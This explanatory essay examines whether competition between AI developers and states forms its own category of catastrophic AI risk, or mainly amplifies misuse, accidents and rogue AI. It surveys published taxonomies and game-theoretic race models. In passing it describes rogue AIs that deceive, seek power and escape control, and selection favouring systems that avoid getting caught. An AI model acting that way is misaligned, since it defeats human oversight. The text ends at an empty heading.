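# The AI race as a category of catastrophic risk

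## What the AI race category claims

An AI race is competition between companies or states that pushes each to build, deploy or rely on artificial intelligence sooner than it would if its rivals held back. The term covers firms that rush products to market and militaries that hand decisions to software because an adversary may do the same. Some researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI list this competition as a source of catastrophe in its own right, while others treat it as a condition that makes other dangers worse.

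Anyone who lists catastrophic AI risks has to decide whether to include the AI race as a separate entry, called a *race category*, alongside people who use AI to do harm, accidents, and AI systems that escape control. The list is incomplete without a race category if competition can cause a disaster in a way the other entries don't cover. If competition only makes the disasters under those entries more likely, a race category lists them a second time. Adding up the risks then gives too high a total because of *double counting*, which means including the same possible catastrophe more than once because it appears under several causes.

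### The 2023 overview

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the risks into four categories by source, one of which is the AI race, and labels each by its kind of cause. All three writers worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, and they wrote for a general audience.

| Category | Kind of cause | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
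| Malicious use | Intentional | People who deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example through bioterrorism, propaganda or mass surveillance |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Competition that drives companies and states to deploy unsafe AI or cede control to AI systems |
| Organizational risks | Accidental | Accidents, leaks and thefts at the organizations that develop and deploy AI |
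| Rogue AIs | Internal | AI systems that pursue flawed or drifting goals, seek power or deceive people, and slip out of control |

Other writers use different terms for much the same things. *Misuse* is a person or group deliberately using AI to cause harm. An *accident* is harm that no person intended and no AI system pursued, caused by a fault or error. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend, and a *rogue AI* is a misaligned system that people can no longer control.

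The race category has a military, a corporate and an evolutionary part. On the military side, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons make war easier to start, because leaders no longer have to send their own soldiers to die. AI could also make cyberattacks on power grids and water systems more frequent and harder to trace. As combat speeds up, commanders come under pressure to let machines decide, and a false alarm on one side can then set off automatic retaliation on the other. Hendrycks and colleagues fear a *flash war*, in which automated military systems escalate the fighting faster than people can intervene. The name echoes the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and a trillion dollars of stock value vanished within minutes. The stock market soon recovered, but a bombed city would take far longer to rebuild.

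The corporate part contains two different worries. The first is that hurried companies cut corners. Ford set out to design and build the Pinto in 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing, competing head-to-head with Airbus, fitted an airliner with new stabilizing software after inadequate testing and pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people. The second worry is that companies will replace their staff with AI, even if none of their products are faulty. A firm that does so can undercut its rivals because AI is cheaper and faster, so the rivals follow. If this goes on long enough, people lose the skills and knowledge to run their own affairs and depend on systems they no longer direct. Hendrycks and colleagues call this enfeeblement. A broader term is *gradual disempowerment*, a slow loss of human influence as AI takes over work and decisions,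 without any single seizure of power.

The evolutionary part generalizes from both. Natural selection operates wherever things vary, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI systems meet these conditions, since developers build on their own most successful models and imitate their rivals'. Selection would then favor whatever helps a system spread. For example, an AI that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks the law, and may win more business.

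After discussing the military and corporate races, and illustrating each with a short disaster story, the three researchers turn to existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or some other disaster from which humanity could not recover. They think its most likely cause would be a failure to cooperate to stop AI races. They give no probability for this large claim, and no figures for the other three categories to compare it with. Much also depends on what they mean by "cause".

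### A race that works through the other categories

A short chapter near the end of the overview covers the connections between risks, including how the race can make the others worse. In its first example, a corporate race leads a company to save money on information security. One of the company's AI systems leaks, and somebody with malicious intent obtains and uses it. The race has raised an organizational risk, which in turn has made malicious use more likely. In another example, an intense race and poor safety practice lead a research team to mistake general gains in capability for progress on safety. That leaves less time to learn how to control the next models, and the company releases one that escapes control. Hendrycks and colleagues add a military case, in which competition produces more potent and more autonomous weapons, so that a loss of control would kill more people.

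An investigator would classify the disaster after the leak as malicious use and the one after the botched release as rogue AI. Neither case would leave any deaths to count separately under the AI race.

This fits poorly with the overview's conclusion, where Hendrycks and colleagues call the four causes "proximate". A proximate cause is the one nearest to the harm, and in the story of the leak the race is the furthest from it. The mismatch may come partly from the source the overview cites for its labels, Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015). Yampolskiy classified the ways a particular AI system can become dangerous. Someone can make it dangerous on purpose or by mistake, its environment can make it dangerous, or it can change itself. He divided each of these by whether it happens before or after deployment, which gives eight categories. He used "environment" to mean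 the machine's surroundings, and his examples include an alien AI extracted from a radio signal and a cosmic ray that flips the one bit on which a system's friendliness depends. None of the eight categories is about competition between developers, and a system that went wrong because its makers were in a hurry would most naturally go under "by mistake". Yampolskiy's causes all act on the machine, but Hendrycks and colleagues use the environmental category for the race, which acts on the makers of AI.

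Even the Center for AI Safety writes, in its web summary of the overview, that taking part in the race "ultimately amplifies global risk for humanity". The word "amplifies" in a summary for general readers is weak evidence, but it accurately describes the race's role in the case of the leaked model.

### Direct causes and amplifiers

A *direct cause* can bring about a catastrophe by its own mechanism, as a spark can start a forest fire. An *amplifier* makes a catastrophe from another cause more likely or more severe. For example, a dry summer cannot start a fire, but it makes a spark more likely to catch and lets the fire spread further.

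Many writers call an amplifier a risk factor. The term "existential risk factor" comes from *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, and *Existential risk factor* defines it as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. Ord has said he wanted to make precise an intuitive idea that had been around for a long time. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he explained his method, which is to ask how far the total risk would fall if we could remove one thing from the coming century and leave everything else as it is. For war between great powers, he guessed that it would fall by about a tenth. Since he put the total at one in six, great-power war would account for roughly one chance in sixty. Such a war could add this much risk without destroying humanity itself, because it spoils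 the cooperation needed to deal with other dangers and encourages countries to build weapons.

Ord pointed out that the figures for separate factors need not add up to the total risk, because pressing the button for one factor removes some of the risk that the button for another would have removed. He also accepted that the same thing can be both a direct risk and a risk factor. He told Andy Fitch in an interview for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* that climate change poses some direct risk but matters more as a risk factor, because disputes over it would leave the world less prepared for other threats. In the same interview he named mass unemployment from AI as another possible risk factor, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues include it in the race category.

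The claim about the most likely cause can be read charitably in terms of Ord's button. Hendrycks and colleagues may mean that stopping AI races would remove more existential risk than any other single change. That could be true even if every catastrophe prevented would have been a case of misuse, accident or misalignment, and it is compatible with their chapter on connections. A stronger reading, for which the leaked model is not evidence, is that the most likely catastrophe is one that competition causes by itself.

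Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) made an older argument, in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, that some dangers are neither misuse nor accidents, though analysts had described both of those well. Their example was the effect of AI on nuclear deterrence or on conflict in cyberspace, where a new technology might destabilize relations between states. They called such a danger a *structural risk*, meaning harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, with no single actor or system at fault. The argument leaves room for a race category but does not show that many risks belong in it.

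### Why competitors accept risks that none of them wants

The usual explanation for why anyone would join a race that endangers everybody, including the racers, is that they face a *collective action problem*, a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than they could have been. The textbook chapter *Collective Action Problems*, in AI Safety, Ethics, and Society, concludes that reliable AI systems are not enough to avoid all risks from AI, because rational actors can still together produce a result that none of them wants.

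*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, an American policy research organization, models this as a game. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI first and receive a payoff A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, c is subtracted from both countries' payoffs to account for the extra danger.

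To illustrate the structure with invented numbers, let A be 10, B be 2, x be one quarter and c be 1. Each cell gives Country 1's expected payoff, then Country 2's.

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1 accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Country 2 holds back, Country 1 gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by holding back. If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 gets 5 by accelerating and 3 by holding back. So Country 1 accelerates whatever it expects Country 2 to do, and Country 2 reasons the same way. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries accelerate and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if both held back.

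The result depends on the size of the danger. If c is 3 instead of 1, each country still gets 6 under mutual restraint, but a country that accelerates while its rival holds back now gets only 5. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, since neither country gains by accelerating alone. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because each country gets 3 and would get 1 if it held back alone. Game theorists call this a coordination game, or a stag hunt. In general, the dilemma holds when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. With these numbers, it ends when c reaches 2.

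*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point with probabilities. In its model, if a country's rival holds back, the country gains from building a superintelligent AI only if the chance of disaster is below W/(W + D), where W is how good victory would be and D is how bad disaster would be. The limit is 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Hendrycks and colleagues give a gloomier example in which military leaders accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction because the alternative is a 99 percent chance of losing a war. On a simple expected-loss calculation, accepting that risk makes sense only to someone who considers extinction less than about ten times as bad as defeat. The example also assumes that the enemy will not hold back, and against such an enemy accelerating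 is the better choice in both versions of the table.

So the game can explain why governments would run a risk that they all dislike, but it doesn't specify what the risk is. Abraham and colleagues use c to cover the misuse of AI to make new weapons, an AGI that nobody controls, and instability between great powers. The overview already has categories for misuse and for uncontrolled AI, so only the instability might be specific to the race.

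Hendrycks and colleagues show that accidents do not need a race. They cite Chernobyl, the Challenger shuttle and the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory as disasters that happened under little competitive pressure. The anthrax is a doubtful example, since the laboratory was part of a Cold War military rivalry. For the race category to stand on its own, a race would also have to be able to cause a catastrophe without an accident. The *residual race risk* is the chance that a race would still end in catastrophe if nobody misused AI, every system pursued the aims that its developers and operators intended, and nothing broke or leaked. The Pinto and the leaked model contribute nothing to it. A flash war that begins with a false alarm is harder to place, and an economy in which people have handed decisions to obedient, well-built machines may be the best candidate. Someone compiling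 a list of risks needs to know whether the race category has a separate mechanism, repeats the dangers already listed, or does some of each.

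## Choosing a place for competition: what published overviews did

Published lists of AI risks treat competition in different ways. Some give it its own heading, and others make it one line among two dozen. It can also go inside a wider category of structural or systemic risk, or stay outside the categories as something that makes all of them worse. Two recent official lists have no entry for it. Where competition went depended mostly on what the list was for. Different estimates of how dangerous a race would be seem to explain little of the variation.

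### A heading of its own

The 2023 overview gave the AI race its own category because Hendrycks and colleagues sorted risks by kind of cause, and competition was their environmental cause. Hendrycks's 2024 textbook, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, opens with the same four categories. Its first chapter has 14 pages on the race, eight on malicious use and nine on organizational risks. A later chapter covers competition again as part of a general theory of collective action problems. The overlap does little harm in a textbook because readers won't add up the risks from each chapter. Students who have only thought about terrorists and runaway machines learn that ordinary rivalry can be dangerous too.

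Hendrycks dropped the four categories when he wrote for a different audience. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on national security, with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It groups the dangers under strategic competition between states, terrorism and loss of control, with no heading for corporate rivalry. The paper's recommended strategy has three parts: deterrence, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and competitiveness, which includes making AI chips domestically. The paper therefore treats competition between states as both a danger and a policy, which is consistent if the states are in a prisoner's dilemma.

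### One line among twenty-four

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain the AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks that others have listed. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI risk repository* that they built it because authors use the same word for different dangers. "Privacy", for instance, can mean a model leaking personal data or a government watching its citizens. They wanted a shared reference that regulators could use to define vague terms such as "harm", and that companies could use as a checklist before releasing a product.

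In April 2024 the team searched an index of academic papers and seven preprint servers for classifications of AI risk. The search, together with reference lists and experts' suggestions, produced 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that ranked the most likely candidates first, then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Later suggestions brought the collection to 74 documents, which list 1,725 risks in total. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) added the last nine documents.

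Some of these documents explain how a risk arises, while others describe the harm that results. Slattery and colleagues could not fit both into one scheme, so they made two. Their Causal Taxonomy records who or what caused a risk, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the risk arises before or after an AI system's release. Their Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by the hazard or harm involved, in seven domains and 24 subdomains. They built each scheme by trying to code the collected risks with an existing one and changing it wherever it failed. For harms, they started from Weidinger and colleagues' *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022). Competition was among the most common topics that taxonomy had no category for, so they added a subdomain called "competitive dynamics" under socioeconomic and environmental harm.

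The AI Risk Repository started its classification of causes from Yampolskiy's taxonomy, which the 2023 overview also cites for its four labels. The repository dropped his environmental cause over three rounds of revision. Coders now attribute each risk to a human, an AI system or "other", which covers unclear cases and interactions between people and AI. No option describes many companies pushing one another into an outcome none of them wanted.

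The 2024 version of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues), which was revised in 2025, shows this effect. Its coders attributed 68 percent of the entries under competitive dynamics to human decisions and 11 percent to AI systems, and put the rest under "other". They classed 42 percent as intentional, 42 percent as unintentional and the rest as unclear. They followed the wording of the original documents, so these figures reflect how other authors describe a race. Both descriptions of intent are defensible. In RAND's game, for example, each country accelerates on purpose, but neither wants the danger that follows.

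These percentages fit a total of 19 entries. A count of the public records now gives 18, from 12 documents, or about 1 percent of the risks in the database. Three come from the 2023 overview and four from Uuk and colleagues' *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which places them among the sources of systemic risk. Slattery told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that he was surprised how seldom competition came up. It appeared in 12 percent of frameworks in the first version of the repository and 21 percent in the 2025 revision. That is still well below average, since the average document covers eight of the 24 subdomains and the average subdomain therefore appears in about a third of documents.

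The small number partly reflects how Slattery and colleagues selected and classified documents, so it is not a reliable measure of how much competition matters. They excluded documents about a single category of risk, which ruled out any paper entirely about AI races, regardless of quality. They also excluded documents about sources of risk at a high level of abstraction, and they assigned each entry to one subdomain even when it fitted several.

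That last rule spreads the contents of the 2023 race category across several categories. The longer descriptions in the earlier version put hurried product releases and military arms races under competitive dynamics. Organizations that hand control to AI to stay competitive come under loss of human agency. Autonomous weapons are mostly under weapons and mass harm, on the grounds that people deliberately use them, and selection pressures are under multi-agent risks. Someone who filters the database for competitive dynamics will therefore find concerns about cutting corners but miss most of those about enfeeblement.

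The definition has a similar bias. *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's repository website, describes competitors who develop and deploy AI quickly for advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". Under this definition, the race amplifies other risks, but the database cannot record that because, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't capture interactions between risks.

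### Inside structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced structural risk in 2019 as a third kind of danger, alongside misuse and accidents. They objected that talk of misuse and accidents draws attention, and then policy, to the last step before the harm, meaning the person who abused the technology or the system that failed. The structural category was meant to make people consider earlier causes, including competition.

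Google DeepMind, one of the companies in the race, adopted such a category in its 2025 report on the safety of artificial general intelligence. The report's summary page, *Risk Areas*, divides the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, with the aim of grouping those that call for similar countermeasures. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. Mistakes happen because the world is complicated, and structural risks come from factors such as incentives and culture.

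The page also calls a harm structural if nobody could have prevented it simply by changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. This test usefully divides the race category. The disaster in the 2023 overview's story of the leaked model is not structural, because better security at a single company would have prevented it. The harm is structural when a whole industry replaces its staff with AI, since one firm that keeps its people loses business and the rest carry on.

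A flash war between two states is a difficult case for the test. Better controls on one side's weapons might have stopped the escalation. If so, the war is not a structural risk under the test, even if the race is the reason neither side had those controls. The test works well for large groups, where no single member makes much difference, and less well for a race between two competitors.

None of the page's five examples of structural risk is a race between AI developers. The closest is a gradual loss of human control over political and economic decisions. DeepMind's report then concentrates on misuse and misalignment, which it describes as the most significant severe risks that DeepMind can address. It leaves mistakes to ordinary safety engineering and structural risks to society at large. This division is reasonable for a technical plan, because a developer cannot remove its competitors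 through engineering. DeepMind could still slow down or lobby for rules that bind everyone, but neither is a technical measure.

### Outside the categories

*AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) leaves competition out of its categories of risk, which are misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. It is an online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) for policymakers, researchers, engineers and concerned citizens. Its chapter *Risks* (Grey and Segerie, 2024) defines systemic risks as those that emerge from AI's interaction with politics, society and the economy, where no single entity is liable. The book groups its countermeasures the same way, with one category of strategy for each category of risk.

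Competition appears separately, among the factors that make all three categories worse. CeSIA's *Risk Amplifiers* has seven of these:

- accidents
- indifference
- unpredictability
- systems whose workings nobody understands
- the scale of deployment
- race dynamics
- coordination challenges

CeSIA includes race dynamics because safety costs money and competitors may skimp on it to move faster. This reasoning fits the label, as the Pinto and the leaked model show.

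The rest of CeSIA's discussion fits the label less well. Following Dafoe, CeSIA argues that competition can make people sacrifice anything that slows them down, not just safety. Privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies may already be eroding for this reason. Employers can currently sacrifice workers' well-being only so far, because miserable workers are often less productive. Automation could remove that limit, since the most efficient workers might then be joyless ones. If that happened, competition would cause the harm directly, rather than amplify a separate accident, attack or rogue system.

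Competition appears again inside one of the categories. According to CeSIA's *Systemic Risks*, companies that don't automate may become uncompetitive, and each round of automation adds to the pressure for the next. One illustration is the "production web", a story from Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) in which automated companies drive out slower ones that employ people and eventually use up the resources that humans need to live. CeSIA stresses that systemic harm can arise even when every AI system works as its designers intended.

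The same book thus puts competition in two places. Both can be right if the amplifier covers how a race affects other risks and the systemic category covers what a race does by itself. Accidents are a stranger case. The Atlas treats them as an amplifier and the 2023 overview bases a whole category on them, yet a bad enough accident would be a catastrophe by itself.

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and written for governments, made a similar choice. It sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, then covered competition in a separate section on cross-cutting risk factors, which contribute to several risks at once. The report warns that developers fighting for market share may have little incentive to spend money on reducing risks.

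Slattery and colleagues coded the interim report for their repository and found 11 of the 24 subdomains in it, but not competitive dynamics. This is another reason to distrust a count of entries as a measure of concern, since the count can miss authors who treat competition as important but don't call it a risk.

### No entry at all

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, a later report in the same series, keeps the three categories and has no entry for an AI race. The systemic risks it lists are effects on jobs and on human autonomy. It discusses competition as one reason risks are hard to manage, because competition creates pressure to put speed ahead of caution.

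The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) helps developers of advanced models show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An AI race is not one of the four. Including it would be odd, because a company can test whether its model helps people make a pathogen, but testing the model won't show how competitors will behave.

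The Code calls these four "systemic risks", a term the Atlas uses in nearly the opposite sense. In EU law, it means large-scale harm connected with the capabilities of the most powerful models, which can include harm caused by one terrorist using one model. In the Atlas, it means harm that no single system or person is responsible for. Merging the two lists by heading would put bioweapons and the slow automation of the economy in the same category.

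| Date | Scheme | Place of competition | Stated reason or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Within structural risk | To look beyond the last step before the harm |
| 2023, 2024 | Hendrycks and colleagues; the textbook | A category of its own | To cover four kinds of cause |
| May 2024 | Interim international report | A cross-cutting risk factor | To inform governments; competition contributes to several risks |
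| 2024 | Grey and colleagues | An amplifier, and again within systemic risks | To teach newcomers and match risks with strategies |
| 2024–2026 | Slattery and colleagues | One of 24 subdomains | To give everyone a common reference |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind | Within structural risks, though not among the examples | To group risks by countermeasure |
| 2025 | *Superintelligence Strategy* | A heading for competition between states only | To guide national security policy |
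| 2025 | EU code of practice | None among the four specified risks | To help developers comply with the law |
| 2026 | International AI Safety Report | No entry; an obstacle to managing risks | To summarize the evidence for governments |

### How the sorting rule decides the answer

Two cases show why these schemes disagree. In the first, a version of the leaked-model story, terrorists steal a model from a company in a hurry and use it to make a pathogen. The second is gradual disempowerment in an automated economy, where companies hand decisions to AI because their competitors do, and the AI always does what its owners ask.

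In a list sorted by fault, the pathogen falls under misuse because the terrorists are plainly to blame, and the company may also be to blame for carelessness. The automated economy has no obvious culprit, so it needs a structural or systemic category. Competition appears in such a list only where the compiler finds no person or machine to blame. The Atlas's three categories come close to following this rule.

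A list sorted by harm would instead put the pathogen under biological weapons and the automated economy under loss of human control. Competition would have no entry of its own, because a race leads to the harm but is not itself the harm. An emergency planner may prefer such a list, because a hospital needs the same number of beds whether or not competition led to the outbreak.

Competition matters again if the compiler classifies risks by who must act. The company's own engineers could have prevented the theft. But if good security is too expensive for a company whose rivals go without it, someone has to require it of all of them. The automated economy needs that kind of common rule from the start. A legislature might therefore want an entry for competition that covers everything companies won't fix individually. A developer classifying its own risks the same way has reason to leave competition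 out, as DeepMind largely did.

All three lists can be correct, and their authors can agree about every fact in both cases. So whether an overview gives the race a chapter or leaves it out tells us little about how dangerous a race is. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did disagree substantively with earlier writers about which dangers people were overlooking. Most of the later differences look more like different ways of organizing the same material.

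### Two rules in one list

The usual mistake is to change the sorting rule partway down the list. Suppose a report on road deaths has entries for drunk drivers, faulty brakes and icy roads. The first two identify who or what failed, while the third describes the conditions. A death caused by a drunk driver skidding on ice belongs under two headings, and the report has no rule for choosing between them.

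*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses two different rules to sort risks into four categories. Malicious use, organizational risks and rogue AI are defined by who or what went wrong, while the AI race is defined by the conditions in which it happened. Calling all four "causes" is loosely true but hides this difference.

Slattery and colleagues made separate taxonomies of causes and harms to avoid mixing the two. But their causal taxonomy had no option for competition, so they put it in the taxonomy of harms, beside inequality and environmental damage. The next subdomain, "governance failure", has the same defect, because a regulator that can't keep up with AI is a reason why harm happens and only rarely a harm in itself.

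Overlap among the 24 subdomains matters little to an auditor who uses them as a checklist, because considering the same disaster twice only takes extra time, but it matters a great deal to anyone who attaches numbers to them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks, places competitive dynamics among the five likely to cause the most severe harm, along with weapons and cyberattacks. Adding up such ratings would risk counting the same harm twice.

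A compiler can avoid the problem by sorting the rows of a table by one rule and giving competition a column. The rows for engineered pandemics and loss of control would then each have a space for how much a race adds to that risk's probability. Only the residual race risk would need its own row.

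## Tracing how competition raises other risks

A column for competition is useful only if someone can say how a race makes a pandemic or a loss of control more likely, and by how much. Since 2013 a small group of philosophers and economists has tried to work this out with formal models. In most of these models, a competitor who hurries is more likely to win a prize but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms everyone. The models otherwise disagree, even about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

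### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a ceiling μ, with all values equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions don't affect this probability, because those teams never finish their AIs.

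A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to AI researchers' real position, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε while the others keep theirs unchanged, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least as large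 as en, they take full precautions.

With two teams, a ceiling of 1 and an enmity of 1, each team settles on a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the safety level falls to one fifth and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. With two teams and half the enmity, the chance of disaster falls to zero.

What the teams know also matters. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when the ceiling is 1:

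| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, disaster is least likely when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, because with full precautions it would almost certainly lose. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from the leader, which lowers its safety until the runner-up would no longer find it worth taking even greater risks to overtake it. At that point, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity. At an enmity of 1, a leader who is ahead by only 0.1 therefore has a safety level of 0.1 and builds an AI with a 90 percent chance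 of causing a disaster.

People playing a simplified AI race behave somewhat like the weak teams. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Their choices also depended on their opponent's previous move. A company facing legal and reputational risks might be more careful, but the result suggests that the effect doesn't require perfectly calculating players.

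Even in this model, adding teams sometimes lowers the risk of disaster. When the ceiling μ is high, capability decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. If teams know only their own capability, the ceiling is 5 and the enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in these conditions, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

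### The number of competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competition between firms rather than teams. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

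They also found that when the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, yet firms keep racing. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe harms a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 60 percent chance of destroying everyone, whoever builds it. A firm values destruction at −1, winning at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If the firm has no rivals, building AGI has an expected value of 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2, so it should not build. If a rival will build AGI regardless, staying out has an expected value of −0.6, while joining the race with an even chance of winning has an expected value of −0.4, so the firm should join. The same reasoning could explain why some heads of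 AI companies warn of disaster and ask for common rules while continuing to spend billions.

In some versions of the Harris model, competition does not reduce safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also makes catastrophe less likely below the critical number of firms, because each firm can do more safety work while developing faster, but more likely above that number. A new competitor can help if it is a cautious, publicly supported project whose presence encourages private firms to slow down. A firm that can convincingly commit to a slower pace may also lead its rivals to slow down.

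A year earlier, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) found that the danger was greatest with two competitors. In its model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, and the players then compete for a prize. The least restricted technology determines the chance of a catastrophe for everyone.

If the harm from a catastrophe is ten times the benefit of winning, the risk depends heavily on how much a technical advantage affects who wins. When Polborn's parameter for this effect is 30, a small advantage matters a lot, and the safest stable outcome has a 42 percent chance of catastrophe with two players and a 32 percent chance with five. The chances fall to 6.7 and 4.5 percent when the parameter is 3 and an advantage matters much less. The outcome in which every player abandons all restraint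 is also always stable, since a single cautious player would only reduce its own chance of winning.

Armstrong's model and Polborn's differ over when recklessness endangers the reckless competitor. In Armstrong's, a team's missing precautions matter only if it wins. More rivals make winning less likely, so the team risks less by skimping on safety. In Polborn's, the most reckless player endangers itself whether or not it would have won. Extra rivals don't reduce that risk, but they do make it less likely that a little more recklessness will win the prize. Polborn's assumption seems closer to reality if several companies have comparable systems and any of them could cause a disaster. But in his later model with Harris colleagues, more competitors again increase the danger, so the number of competitors alone is a poor guide to it.

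### When danger slows the race

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. That month, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. Their conclusion is more hopeful than those drawn from the earlier models, at least for very dangerous technologies.

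The two firms in the model can change speed at any moment, from a complete stop to top speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within the limit set by this knowledge. If it goes further, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, racing and restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do. If it is high, only restraint is stable, and the leader stops at some point and waits until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up.

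In the simplest version, the rate of disaster is constant once the firms pass the safe limit. Suppose the profits of two evenly matched firms grow by 10 percent a year at top speed, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as the firms can. Slowing to the pace of safety knowledge would lower their annual profit growth by 5 percentage points, so both would prefer permanent restraint to permanent racing if the rate of disaster were above 5 percent a year. Each might still be tempted to pull ahead while the other held back. The temptation is greater when firms can hide their best systems, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival reacts.

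*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that the size of the catastrophe does nothing to deter a race. Every player bears the same loss, so it cancels out when players decide when to deploy. The results probably differ because the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can reduce the danger by stopping, since its own system sets the risk. A bigger disaster gives a firm no extra reason to stop if its rival will cause it anyway. A race among several close rivals with secret AI models looks more like that case.

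Competition can even make companies too cautious from a commercial point of view. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, modeled two firms that can release an AI product now or test it privately first. The advantage of being early can make both release too soon. But when their technologies are similar and private tests reveal little, each may wait to see what happens to the other's product. Waiting works only because the firms can withdraw an unsafe product, and withdrawal would not help after human extinction.

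Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found another exception among firms that build products on someone else's language model. Competition generally leads these firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The model's supplier may spend too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit. Tsoy's examples of harm are toxic output, malicious use and misinformation, so the same incentives may not protect against catastrophes.

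### Ten percent against ninety-nine

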